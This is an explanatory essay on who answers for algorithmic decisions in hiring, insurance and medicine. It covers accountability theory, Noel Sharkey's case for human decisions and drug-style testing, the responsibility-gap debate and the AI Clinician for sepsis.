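# Human accountability for algorithmic decisions in medicine, employment and insurance

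## What a chain of human accountability is

An algorithmic decision is one that software makes about a person, or that someone makes about a person by relying on the software's output. Such decisions include which patient a hospital doctor should see first, who gets a job interview and what an insurer charges a driver for cover. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the people affected can struggle to find out who can explain the outcome and who can change it. A chain of accountability is the linked set of people and organisations who each answer for their part in a decision, from the design of the software to the final appeal.

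### One rejected application

In this invented example, Ruth Hallam applies to a supermarket company for a job as a stock controller. Six hundred people apply. The company runs every application through a program that scores it from 0 to 100 and ranks the applications. A software firm built the program two years earlier from the records of people other retailers had hired. The firm's engineers set it to predict who would stay in a post for at least a year, and it learned from those records to mark down anyone who had held several short jobs. Ruth left two jobs within months because she was caring for her father. She scores 41 and ranks 212th. A recruiter, who has one afternoon for this vacancy, reads the top 40 applications and invites eight people to interview. The company's system emails a rejection to the other 592.

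Ruth writes to ask why. Someone in the personnel department looks up her score, confirms the result and replies that she did not match the profile. She then complains to the head of personnel, who chose the software and set the recruiter's hours. After that she complains to the public body that enforces equality law, and her last resort would be a court.

The software firm is the developer, the organisation that builds or sells the software. The supermarket company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the software to decide about people. Statutes define both terms more narrowly. The recruiter and the colleague who answered Ruth's letter are human reviewers, who check an output before it takes effect or after a complaint. The head of personnel is the senior manager. Each made choices that helped decide Ruth's application, and each can owe somebody an explanation.

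| Link | What it chose in Ruth's case | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to predict, which records to learn from, what limits to tell buyers about | The deployer, under their contract; a regulator or court where the law reaches that far |
| Deployer | Whether to buy the program, how to use the ranking, what to tell applicants | Applicants, the regulator, the courts |
| Human reviewer | Which applications to read, whether to depart from a score | The senior manager |
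| Senior manager | How much time reviewers get, and whether they may overrule the program | The company's directors |
| Regulator or court | Whether the explanations are good enough, and what follows if they are not | Higher courts, the legislature |

The developer's link can include more than one firm. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, separates the providers who supply the underlying model from the integrators who build prompts, tools and interfaces on top of it. A hiring program built this way would have two or more firms in the first row of the table.

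### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on algorithms uses a definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a test for whether European Union bodies were accountable, but found that people used the word for almost anything good, from efficiency to integrity. He narrowed it to a relation between two parties. One, the actor, must explain its conduct and give reasons for it. The other, the forum, can question the actor and judge the answers, and its verdict may have consequences for the actor. The definition is now used well beyond public bodies. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), for example, applies it to fairness audits of language models, with the regulator as the forum.

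Bovens describes account-giving as a sequence of three stages. The actor informs the forum about what it did, usually giving reasons if there was a failure; the forum questions the account; and the forum passes judgment. Ruth's correspondence barely completes the first stage, because the letter restated the result without giving reasons. She can write back, but she cannot impose consequences on the company. She becomes part of a working forum only when the equality body or a court supports her.

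Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from giving information voluntarily. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because forums often judge an actor's conduct favourably and may even reward it. His definition seems better suited to companies, which can publish any amount of material about their software without having to defend a single decision.

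Transparency is therefore necessary for accountability but not sufficient. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the related terms by who starts the exchange. An organisation "pushes" general information about its system, while an affected person or an inspector "pulls" the information needed for a challenge. The paper cites guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute under which a proper explanation includes the name of whoever to contact for a human review. A web page about the supermarket's "fair and modern hiring technology" would be push, but Ruth needs to pull the information for a challenge.

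*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes from Bovens four questions that any arrangement has to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The second question can be hard to settle because Ruth may be complaining about her own rejection or about a rule that lowers carers' scores in general, and an explanation that answers one complaint may not answer the other. The person held accountable need not be the one who did the damage. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may choose someone because they hold a senior post, have the money to pay or are in a position to explain.

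These separate relations form a chain because most people in it both hold others to account and are held to account themselves. In Bovens's description of parliamentary government, a minister is the forum for civil servants and an actor before parliament, and only those at the two ends have a single role. The head of personnel likewise questions the recruiter and answers to the directors. If she never asks the recruiter how many applications went unread, she cannot tell the directors.

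Software cannot be a link in the chain. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who revisits her 1996 essay on computerised societies in a paper with Cooper and colleagues, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing. No one can sue or punish software either. "The system rejected you" may describe events accurately, but it doesn't identify anyone who can be questioned.

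### Cause, blame and liability

People often use "responsible" for four different things, and Ruth's case pulls them apart.

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions produced it. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) starts from the usual test, which is whether the outcome would have happened without what that person did or failed to do. Several people in Ruth's case were causes by this test. She might have ranked higher if the engineers had chosen something else to predict, and the recruiter, reading at the same speed, would have reached her if the head of personnel had allowed six afternoons instead of one. Passing the test does not make any of them the main cause. Thompson also addresses the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in large organisations. If it clears one person,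 it clears each of the others in turn, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to bring about the same result.

Moral responsibility concerns whether blame is fair, and it requires more than a causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), revised in 2023, lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The engineers may say that they never thought about carers. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and he rejects it if a competent person should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The recruiter may say that she had no choice because she had one afternoon for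 600 applications. In Thompson's view, having few options reduces her blame but does not remove it. She could have told her manager that she was reading one application in fifteen. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the software did.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft for the Council of Europe, sets out the models a legal system can choose from. It can require proof of intention or culpability, or base liability on negligence, which means taking unreasonable risks. It can also impose strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove fault, or make insurance compulsory. Each model strikes a different balance between the freedom of those who act and the security of those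 who may get hurt, and Yeung regards none as self-evidently correct for harm to health or property. For human rights violations, however, Yeung writes that responsibility is generally understood to be strict.

Accountability overlaps with all of these but is not the same as any of them. The head of personnel had never heard of Ruth and may deserve little blame, but she should still answer for the decision because of the post she holds. The company might discharge its liability by settling a lawsuit without anyone ever explaining the score. The recruiter owes her manager an account of the afternoon even if no one broke the law. This looseness is useful because complainants would rarely get started if they had to prove cause and blame before anyone was obliged to speak to them, since the people they are complaining about hold the evidence.

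### Three degrees of automation

Software can play a larger or smaller part in a decision. At one extreme, it decides alone. The supermarket, for example, could have the program reject everyone who scores below 50 without human review. In other cases, the software recommends a decision, and a person has to adopt the recommendation before anything happens. The risk scores that judges in several American states use for sentencing and parole are an example. Software can also just put cases in order or flag some for human attention, without proposing what to do about them.

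Even sorting, which sounds the most harmless, can settle outcomes without a human decision. When Ruth applied, the recruiter made decisions on 40 applicants. Nobody made a decision, in any ordinary sense, about the other 560. They got the email because the ranking placed them too low for the recruiter to reach in the time available. An organisation that only sorts can claim that people make all its decisions, but the claim is wrong whenever there are more cases than reviewers have time for and the rest get a default answer. The order then settles the outcome for everyone the reviewers don't reach. The same is true of a hospital's list of patients to call back, if the staff never get to the bottom of it.

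Sorting also skews the check that remains. The recruiter sees only the applications near the top of the list, so she can catch a weak candidate whom the program ranked too high but not a strong one whom it ranked too low. Because the candidates she sees are plausible, the program may look better to her than it is, unless someone also gives her a sample from further down. There will be no record of why Ruth failed, because no one considered her application.

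The degree of automation therefore depends on the deployer's staffing as well as the developer's code. If the recruiter had to read all 600 applications before inviting anyone, the same program would change little except the order in which she read them. Meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome, so an organisation has to pay for it.

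### Many hands

Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute in so many ways to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and found the problem at four levels, which Cooper and colleagues restate. Companies develop software with no single person in charge of every design choice. Separate groups write different parts of a program and take other parts from outside. The finished program relies on other programs. When a physical machine is involved, it can be unclear whether the code or the hardware failed. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, adds people who choose the data, decide what to predict or pick the best of many trial versions. It also adds ready-made models that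 many people built.

Accountability between companies is difficult partly because a deployer may not know about a risk that its suppliers built in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three possible reasons: the supplier knows about the risk but does not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons; the supplier does not know either; or the risk comes from the way several components interact and appears only in use. Arrangements with more than one operator are fairly common. In the survey of organisations behind *Accountability Capture* (2025), 91 per cent of responses named in-house staff among those operating their algorithmic systems and 39 per cent named other businesses, so at least 30 per cent named both.

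Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that it doesn't have to identify the individuals responsible. It can start with the person at the top and work down. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he thinks suits only small groups of equals. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does, which he considers the most morally adequate option. Thompson objects to relying on the organisation's accountability alone, because fines and reforms ultimately affect individuals regardless of what they did. He would also appoint specific people in advance to oversee how the organisation works and correct it, so that they can be held responsible if they fail to do so. He admits that this adds to the number of people among whom responsibility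 is divided.

Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through borrowed components an addressable technical challenge. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable regardless of effort. One example is what the paper calls nominal responsibility, where someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. The study draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews, so it can identify such conditions but not show how common they are. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because accountability is impossible only as long as the arrangement lasts. If the supermarket's contract gives it no right to question the developer, the recruiter's diligence won't help Ruth, but a different contract might.

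### Opacity and automation bias

A system is opaque when the people who use it or are subject to it cannot find out how it reaches its results. Nguyen and colleagues attribute opacity to proprietary claims, strategy, and models that are inherently hard to explain. A developer can end secrecy by disclosing how a system works, but disclosing a very complex model may not help anyone understand it. Opacity breaks a chain at the stage where the actor should inform the forum. The personnel department could see that Ruth had scored 41 but not why, so its reply may have contained everything it knew. Under Thompson's test this is a weak excuse for the company, which chose to buy a program that it could not explain. Even if the model were disclosed, knowing that short jobs lowered the score would not reveal who decided that the program should predict whether someone would stay for a year.

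Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some writers use the term differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies it to people who trust a system too little, such as a radiation machine operator in the 1980s who ignored cryptic error messages because she had seen so many. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the systems themselves remove the conditions for moral reasoning in people who defer to them. The narrower sense is the one that matters for human review, because if a reviewer accepts whatever the program proposes, the chain looks complete, with a name against every decision, but nobody has exercised judgement.

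The same risk arises at the appeal. Ruth's complaint went to someone who looked up the score and confirmed it, which tests only whether the company had copied the number correctly. Yet a person can add the most at an appeal. According to a 2023 post on the Blog of the APA, run by the American Philosophical Association, a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, and this program had no field for a sick father. A human reviewer could have asked about the two short jobs and weighed the answer. The reviewer might have done so badly, since the same post warns that human decision-makers make mistakes and may be prejudiced, but someone could then have asked the reviewer to explain the decision.

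## Noel Sharkey's case for human decisions and drug-style testing

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks a person should decide an application like Ruth's from the start, not only when she complains. He argues that decision software has repeatedly turned out to be biased and that nobody can look inside it to find out why. He wants people to make these decisions until companies have tested the software as extensively as a new drug.

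### From a hiring program to a moratorium

In *Responsible RAS* (2018), a magazine article, Sharkey described software that interviews job candidates through their mobile phones for large companies such as Unilever. It collects 25,000 data points about each candidate's tone of voice and expression, then scores the candidate by similarity to the company's successful employees. Later that year, in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, he added insurance risk, mortgages, bail and prison sentences to the list of troubling uses. He did not list medical treatment, so applying his argument to hospitals extends it, although the Heinrich Böll Foundation's biography, *Noel Sharkey*, names medicine and surgery among the subjects he has worked on since 2006.

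By December 2019 Sharkey wanted strict regulation of all decision algorithms, and he wanted companies and governments to stop using them immediately. Computing's *AI expert calls for end to use of 'racially biased' algorithms* reports that he told the Guardian he had always favoured light regulation but had come to think that "some innovations are well worth stifling". His fullest statement is the Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary *Algorithmic Injustice*, where he also calls for new international law.

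Sharkey held to this view in 2023, when AI experts and public figures signed a statement on the risk of human extinction. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he said that there was no evidence of an existential threat and that looking for one distracts from systems already shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced, including some used in job interviews.

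### The argument in five steps

1. Training data carry old prejudice. Machine learning finds patterns in records, many of them from the internet, where the values of earlier decades survive. Sharkey cites studies in which "man" goes with boss and director while "woman" goes with helper and assistant.
2. Learning systems treat minorities as outliers. An engineer training a robot arm wants the system to ignore stray jerks in the data, but the same smoothing can discard people. In an example from Google, a program that learned from drawings of shoes, mostly plain shoes and trainers, classed high heels as "not shoes".
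3. Nobody can recover the reasons from the model. Training produces large matrices of numbers, and Sharkey knows of no general method for finding out which features of the data led to a particular decision.
4. Companies' own tests miss the bias. Many developers, particularly of police software, insist that their products did well in-house, and outside organisations have had to collect the evidence that they did not.
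5. People must therefore make the decisions that significantly affect human lives until large trials, like those for drugs, validate the software.

If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the records, a program can be wrong about every member and still be right 98 per cent of the time, so a developer who checks only the overall figure will miss the failure. Sharkey's best evidence is a study by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent. Counting errors separately for each group, as she did, could catch this kind of failure.

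His evidence from police use of face recognition is weaker. According to *Are robots out to get us?* (2019), University College Dublin's report of his talk there, he contrasted a 98 per cent recognition rate for clean-shaven white men in the laboratory with British police trials in which 95 per cent of the people picked out of crowds were innocent. The two figures measure different things. Suppose a crowd of 100,000 contains 10 wanted people, and a program recognises all 10 but wrongly flags one in every 500 of the others. It will flag about 200 innocent people, so about 95 per cent of its matches will be wrong even though it classified 99.8 per cent of the crowd correctly. Such a high share of false matches is a good reason not to arrest anyone on a match alone, but it is not evidence of a bias that was hidden in the laboratory tests.

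The claim about unreadable matrices is also limited to deep learning. An employer could instead use a short formula whose weights anyone can read.

Even if all four premises are right, the conclusion needs a rule for what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Sharkey's rule is precautionary and requires companies to produce the evidence. He thinks that ambition in AI has always run ahead of achievement, and that organisations keep using a technology they have invested in heavily despite its failings. He therefore argues that regulators should judge software by what it can do today and ignore promises of later repairs. The British government's approach instead leaves critics to produce the evidence. In a parliamentary answer on AI in robotics, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the government would legislate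 where needed, based on evidence of any serious gaps.

### What each demand adds to a chain

Sharkey's demand that humans decide affects the later links in the chain, the human reviewer and the senior manager. It means that an applicant or a court can question the person who made the decision. He is less clear about how much that person may rely on software. The ban on all decision algorithms that he described to the Guardian would presumably rule out even the ranking that Ruth's recruiter used. The demand in the Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary is only that humans make the decisions, and the supermarket could claim it already complies, because a recruiter chose the eight people to interview. Requiring a human decision strengthens the chain only if the recruiter's involvement is meaningful, and drivers dismissed by software have had to argue in court about whether human involvement was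 meaningful.

Sharkey's demand that companies prove they comply with equality laws affects the developer and the regulator before anyone applies for a job. At present, Ruth has to suspect discrimination and then find evidence in records she does not hold. Under his scheme, a regulator would have evidence about carers, or any other group it asked about, before the supermarket bought the program. However, a trial would not explain Ruth's own score to her. Even if it showed that the program treats groups acceptably overall, an applicant could still receive a wrong decision and have nobody to ask about it.

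Sharkey wants humans to decide "until, and unless" someone validates the software, so a program that passed its trial could presumably decide alone. An older argument for human decisions does not depend on bias and would still apply after validation. The Blog of the APA reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which it found on Twitter. The slide's premise is that a computer "can never be held accountable", and its conclusion is that a computer "must never make a management decision". Trystan Goetze, the philosopher who wrote the post, argues that even the most accurate system will make some errors, and that someone needs to be accountable for those too.

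Amanda Sharkey, also a computer scientist at Sheffield, has a different reason for keeping people in charge. In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017) she argues that robots cannot understand social situations well enough to make moral decisions consistently, and that people should keep them out of roles that require such decisions. She extends the warning to algorithmic decisions that call for human judgement. The kind of fairness trial Noel Sharkey describes would not answer her objection, because a program could produce equal results for every group without understanding why a daughter might leave a job to look after her father.

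Noel Sharkey had made the same demand about weapons before he called for the moratorium. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which lists a statement and guidelines on human control of weapons systems that he posted in April 2018, during United Nations talks. In an article for the ICRC, he presents biased civilian software as a warning against letting machines choose targets. He also co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. In the abstract of a talk, *Human Responsibility in a World Full of Robots*, he asks scientists, researchers and manufacturers to develop a socially responsible attitude to their work because lawmakers struggle to keep up.

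### What a drug-style trial would have to show

In the Guardian interview, which FEED's *Fighting AI bias* (2020) quotes, Sharkey asked for tests on millions of people, or at least hundreds of thousands, until a system "shows no major inbuilt bias". The lower figure is about right in some cases. Suppose a program invites to interview 9 per cent of applicants from a group that makes up one applicant in fifty, and 10 per cent of everyone else. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 7,000 applicants from the group and so about 350,000 altogether. If the program invites only 5 per cent of the group, roughly 10,000 applicants in total are enough. Tests need to be as large as Sharkey proposes when the groups are small, like the minorities in his argument about outliers, and the differences are modest.

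A drug trial also has a comparison group, usually patients who receive a placebo or the existing treatment. In hiring, the equivalent would be human recruiters. Sharkey's standard is absolute, so a program could fail it while discriminating less than the recruiters it would replace. A regulator who followed the full drug-trial method would give the same applications to the program and to recruiters, then compare how fairly each treated the applicants.

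Other parts of the analogy fit less well. A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, but a hiring program's effect depends on each deployer's applicants, its cut-off score and how many hours its reviewers have. The developer may also retrain the program a month after the trial. Researchers can follow every patient who took a drug, but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have made a good stock controller. Testers can at least protect the people in the trial by running the program on past applications, or alongside recruiters who never see the scores.

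A program may also behave differently once people know how to exploit it. Sharkey advised jobseekers in Dublin to write "Oxford" and "Cambridge" on their CVs in white text, which the software would detect but a human reader would not see. A program could pass a trial on ordinary CVs and then favour applicants who used this trick.

Someone has to define bias before a program can be tested for it. A trial could require equal invitation rates for every group, or an equal chance of an invitation for those in each group who would do the job well, and a program may meet one requirement while failing the other. Sharkey does not say which to use. His reference to equality laws suggests that legislatures have already made part of this choice, but those laws do not set a single number that every program must reach.

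His distrust of in-house testing also means that a company could not just run the trial and report the result itself. Drug makers have to satisfy an independent regulator. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the United States Congress in April 2019, would have required less. According to Computing, companies would assess their own systems under Federal Trade Commission guidelines and correct any bias they found. New York City later required employers to have some hiring software audited, which is a step towards Sharkey's proposal but much less demanding than a drug trial.

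### Whether people decide any better

The prejudice in the training data came from people. Sharkey told his Dublin audience that when he moved to London in the 1950s he saw signs reading "No Blacks, No Dogs, No Irish". People also made many of the decisions from which software now learns, so giving decisions back to them might seem to return the problem to its source. Sharkey could reply that people may now be fairer than their records, since he writes that social values have changed enormously in 50 years while old ones remain fixed in the data. That is plausible, but it does not show that today's recruiters are fair enough.

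Jasmine Leonard, writing for the Royal Society of Arts, argues that software is less prone to bias than people are, because computers do not have human cognitive biases unless people design them in or supply biased data. Bias in software is also easier to find, since a program produces many predictions quickly and applies the same rule each time, whereas a person's prejudice may affect only some decisions. A tester needs only the predictions and the actual outcomes, not the code or the training data.

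Like Sharkey, Leonard wants organisations to test software before using it and to reject it if it proves biased. They disagree about what should happen meanwhile and about how hard the testing is. A reader replying to her article asked how much testing would adequately show that a system has no bias, and whether the test data would be relevant to the particular decision being challenged. Leonard's method also assumes that bias is a consistent kind of inaccuracy. If carers do leave jobs sooner than other people, a program that marks them down is predicting correctly and could pass her test. Ruth would still have grounds to complain about the company's choice of what to predict.

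A program's bias is consistent, which makes it easier to measure but also spreads it. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants she reviews, and a colleague may judge them differently, but a program sold to a dozen retailers can mark Ruth down at all of them.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (1996), William Grove and Paul Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' informal judgement with a mechanical rule, such as an equation, for predicting the same outcome. The rule was almost always at least as accurate as the experts, who did clearly better in only eight studies. Grove and Meehl attributed those exceptions partly to chance and partly to the experts having more information than the rule. The findings seriously weaken the argument that humans should decide because they judge better. They matter less to the argument about accountability,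 which would hold even if people were somewhat worse at prediction.

The studies compared accuracy on an outcome that somebody had already chosen, and they predate modern deep learning, so they do not show that every product works. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in 2019 that much of what companies sell as AI is "snake oil". Computing reported that he included programs said to assess applicants from their speech patterns and body language, and that he considered forecasting job performance fundamentally dubious. An employer that scores applicants on tone of voice would need evidence that tone of voice predicts anything about the job, because the good record of statistical prediction in general does not establish that.

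One advantage people retain, regardless of their accuracy, is that others can question them. Goetze gives the example of a loan applicant who asks a financial adviser for reasons and, if the reasons are poor, goes to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. Amanda Sharkey adds that people can reflect on flawed decisions and learn from them. People are still not transparent, since a recruiter may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. But once she has given it, her manager can compare it with how she treated other applicants, and she has to defend any inconsistency.

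### What a moratorium would cost

A ban on algorithms in hiring would not give Ruth's recruiter more time. With 600 applications and one afternoon, she might read only the first 40 to arrive or reject everyone without a particular qualification, and either rule could be as arbitrary as the program's. A moratorium helps only if employers also pay for more reviewers or find a better way to narrow down the applications.

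It would also stop useful software. When Personnel Today reported Sharkey's proposal, it noted that the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation saw enormous potential for algorithms to improve recruitment, for example by recommending jobs that people would not have searched for or thought themselves able to do. The centre also warned that such recommendations must not discriminate. The harm from delay could be greater in medicine. If a program detects an illness that doctors miss, patients suffer while they wait for the trial to finish, just as they do when a regulator delays a good drug.

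Sharkey's precautionary answer is that the software is already causing injustice, so leaving it in use also does harm. Whether a ban or continued use does more harm depends on the decision. In his article for the ICRC, he points out that an unjust civilian decision, unlike a killing, can at least potentially be reversed, although people who suspect discrimination may find legal action difficult. By that reasoning, the case for a moratorium is stronger for weapons than for job applications. In medicine, doctors can correct some errors the next day and others never. A ban on all algorithms that affect people's lives ignores these differences. Requiring more proof where errors are hard to undo would keep most of what Sharkey wants and do less harm than a ban.

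### Is there a responsibility gap?

The IBM slide's premise is that a computer cannot be held accountable, and its conclusion is that a computer must not decide. The conclusion follows only if no person can answer for what the computer does, a situation the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), Mark Coeckelbergh traces two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, to Aristotle and explains why machines that act by themselves and keep learning put both in doubt. Some machines, such as those that trade shares or shoot down missiles, also act too fast for anyone to step in.

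Robert Sparrow applied the reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007) and supplied the step that the slide leaves out. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and he rejected each candidate. The programmers could not predict everything the weapon would do, the commanding officer did not control its choice of target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Because he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

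A hiring program differs from Sparrow's weapon in important ways. Ruth's score came from a program that engineers had finished two years earlier, and the supermarket could have waited a day before rejecting her. Its managers lacked control mainly because they had not arranged for it.

Robert Williamson, a professor of machine learning at Tübingen, denies that delegating a decision removes responsibility for it. In *AI as Mediator* (2021), he imagines deciding to take an umbrella whenever the forecast on his phone gives more than a 30 per cent chance of rain. One morning the figure is lower, so he leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet. He is responsible because he, not the phone, chose the rule and accepted its risk. Williamson thinks the same holds for weightier decisions, which can be traced back to whoever commissioned the chain of technological action. He also sees a benefit in delegation,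 because people who have to write down a rule can then measure how well it works.

The umbrella example shows that a person can be responsible for an outcome that a machine helped to determine, but not which person in an organisation is responsible. Williamson chose the rule, knew the risk and got wet himself, whereas at the supermarket many people shared the choices and Ruth bore the consequences. Williamson admits that finding the right person is not simple at present, and he wants better ways of tracing decisions through technical systems.

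Other writers reject the responsibility gap on related grounds. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* concludes that a world with machines for which no human can fairly be responsible would exist only because humans had chosen to do without practices that assign responsibility. Joanna Bryson and Theodorou argue in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* that engineers understand control fairly well, and that the real problem is the social and political will to assign accountability. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), relies less on the original choice to delegate. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technologies, so learning machines do not by themselves create a gap.

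Even if Matthias and Sparrow are right that blaming an individual is sometimes unfair, the duty to answer remains. Coeckelbergh bases this duty partly on the people affected, because those who use AI owe them reasons. On his view, Ruth is owed an explanation because of her own position as well as the engineers' state of mind.

Goetze accepts the gap in blame but asks developers and users to take responsibility anyway. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may not deserve blame, yet the neighbour expects an apology, an explanation and some effort to put things right. Goetze thinks professionals have a similar relationship to the systems they build or use, so they should explain the decisions, correct the errors and replace any system they cannot explain. He considers legal liability alone, such as Nissenbaum's 1990s proposal to hold software developers strictly liable, at best a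 partial solution. His own proposal is also partial, because a company that takes responsibility voluntarily can stop when it becomes expensive, and Ruth would have no forum to make it continue.

Ignorance, which Thompson rejects as an excuse when it is negligent, also becomes a weaker excuse with time. The first company to use a hiring program might have said honestly that nobody expected it to penalise carers. After years of public warnings from Sharkey and others, a company that buys one without asking for the results by group cannot claim that the problem was unexpected. It may still be unable to predict which applicant the program will treat unfairly, but it knows to check for bias against groups.

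## Who answers for an algorithm's advice on treating sepsis

In 2020, a computer scientist, a hospital doctor and a philosopher examined a program for treating sepsis. They concluded that an intensive-care doctor using it would have less control and less understanding than people usually assume when they blame someone for a decision, even though she should be better placed than most to answer for one that relies on software. Unlike Ruth's recruiter, she has the training to disagree with a program, can examine the patient and has the last word on every dose.

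### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors try to restore the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each a particular patient needs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find the answer in old hospital records, using a program they called the AI Clinician, which they describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

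The training records came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each admission, the researchers extracted 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, and split the data, which covered up to 72 hours, into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm grouped blocks with similar readings into 750 "states". A patient's current state is the only information the program uses, so it does not distinguish between two patients in the same state, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

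The program can recommend five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none of either, which makes 25 combinations. To choose among them it uses reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the series of actions with the best long-term result. The researchers assigned a reward of +100 to a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 to one who died. They counted how often each dose in each state had led to each other state, and left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times. The value of a dose is then an average over what could happen next:

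Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the patient's current state, a is the dose, and T is the share of past cases in which that dose led to the next state, s′. R is the reward, which is zero until the patient's record ends in survival or death. V is the value of the next state if the program chooses every later dose, and γ is a discount of 0.99 per block. Suppose one dose led to a state worth 60 in 80 per cent of cases and to a state worth −40 in the rest. The dose's value is 0.99 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40), or about 40. If every other dose is worth less, the program recommends this one. A new recommendation in one state changes the value of the states that lead to it, so the program recalculates until the recommendations stop changing. Over 18 blocks the discount removes about a sixth of the reward, so a late death counts nearly as much as an early one.

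Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the program from different samples of the Boston records, picked the best and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the program's at 84.5. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time.

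### Why old records cannot show that the advice is safe

No patient in either database received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it, so the researchers had to use cases in which doctors happened to choose the same doses to estimate how patients would have fared under its recommendations. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight. For each block, it divides the probability that the program would choose the dose the patient received by the probability that doctors would, then multiplies the results to get the weight.

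The researchers set the program to follow its own recommendation 99 per cent of the time. If doctors gave the recommended dose to a fifth of the patients in some state and a particular alternative dose to another fifth, the block multiplies the weight of each patient in the first group by about 5 and of each patient in the second by about 0.002. A single disagreement therefore reduces a patient's weight more than 2,000-fold compared with agreement. After 18 blocks, a few patients can determine the estimate.

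Jeter and colleagues published a critique in which the same method rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' treatment in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method can score such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same distortion, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair defence against the specific charge, but they concede that the method can give a high score to a policy that would be disastrous for the sickest patients, so a high score does not prove that a policy is safe.

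As further evidence, the 2018 paper reported that patients whose doses were closest to the program's recommendations died least often. This could be because the recommendations were good, or because doctors gave unusual doses to patients who were already unusually ill. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement learning on the records of 129,000 stroke patients, traces this problem to the reward. If the reward is the patient's recorded outcome, it partly measures how ill the patient was when the doctor chose the treatment.

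*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another danger, which critics raised in 2019. The usual treatments for severely ill patients score badly because many of those patients die, while a rare treatment may score well because a few people who received it survived. Leaving out the rarest transitions gives the AI Clinician some protection. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237, almost a third, doctors rarely gave the dose the program recommended.

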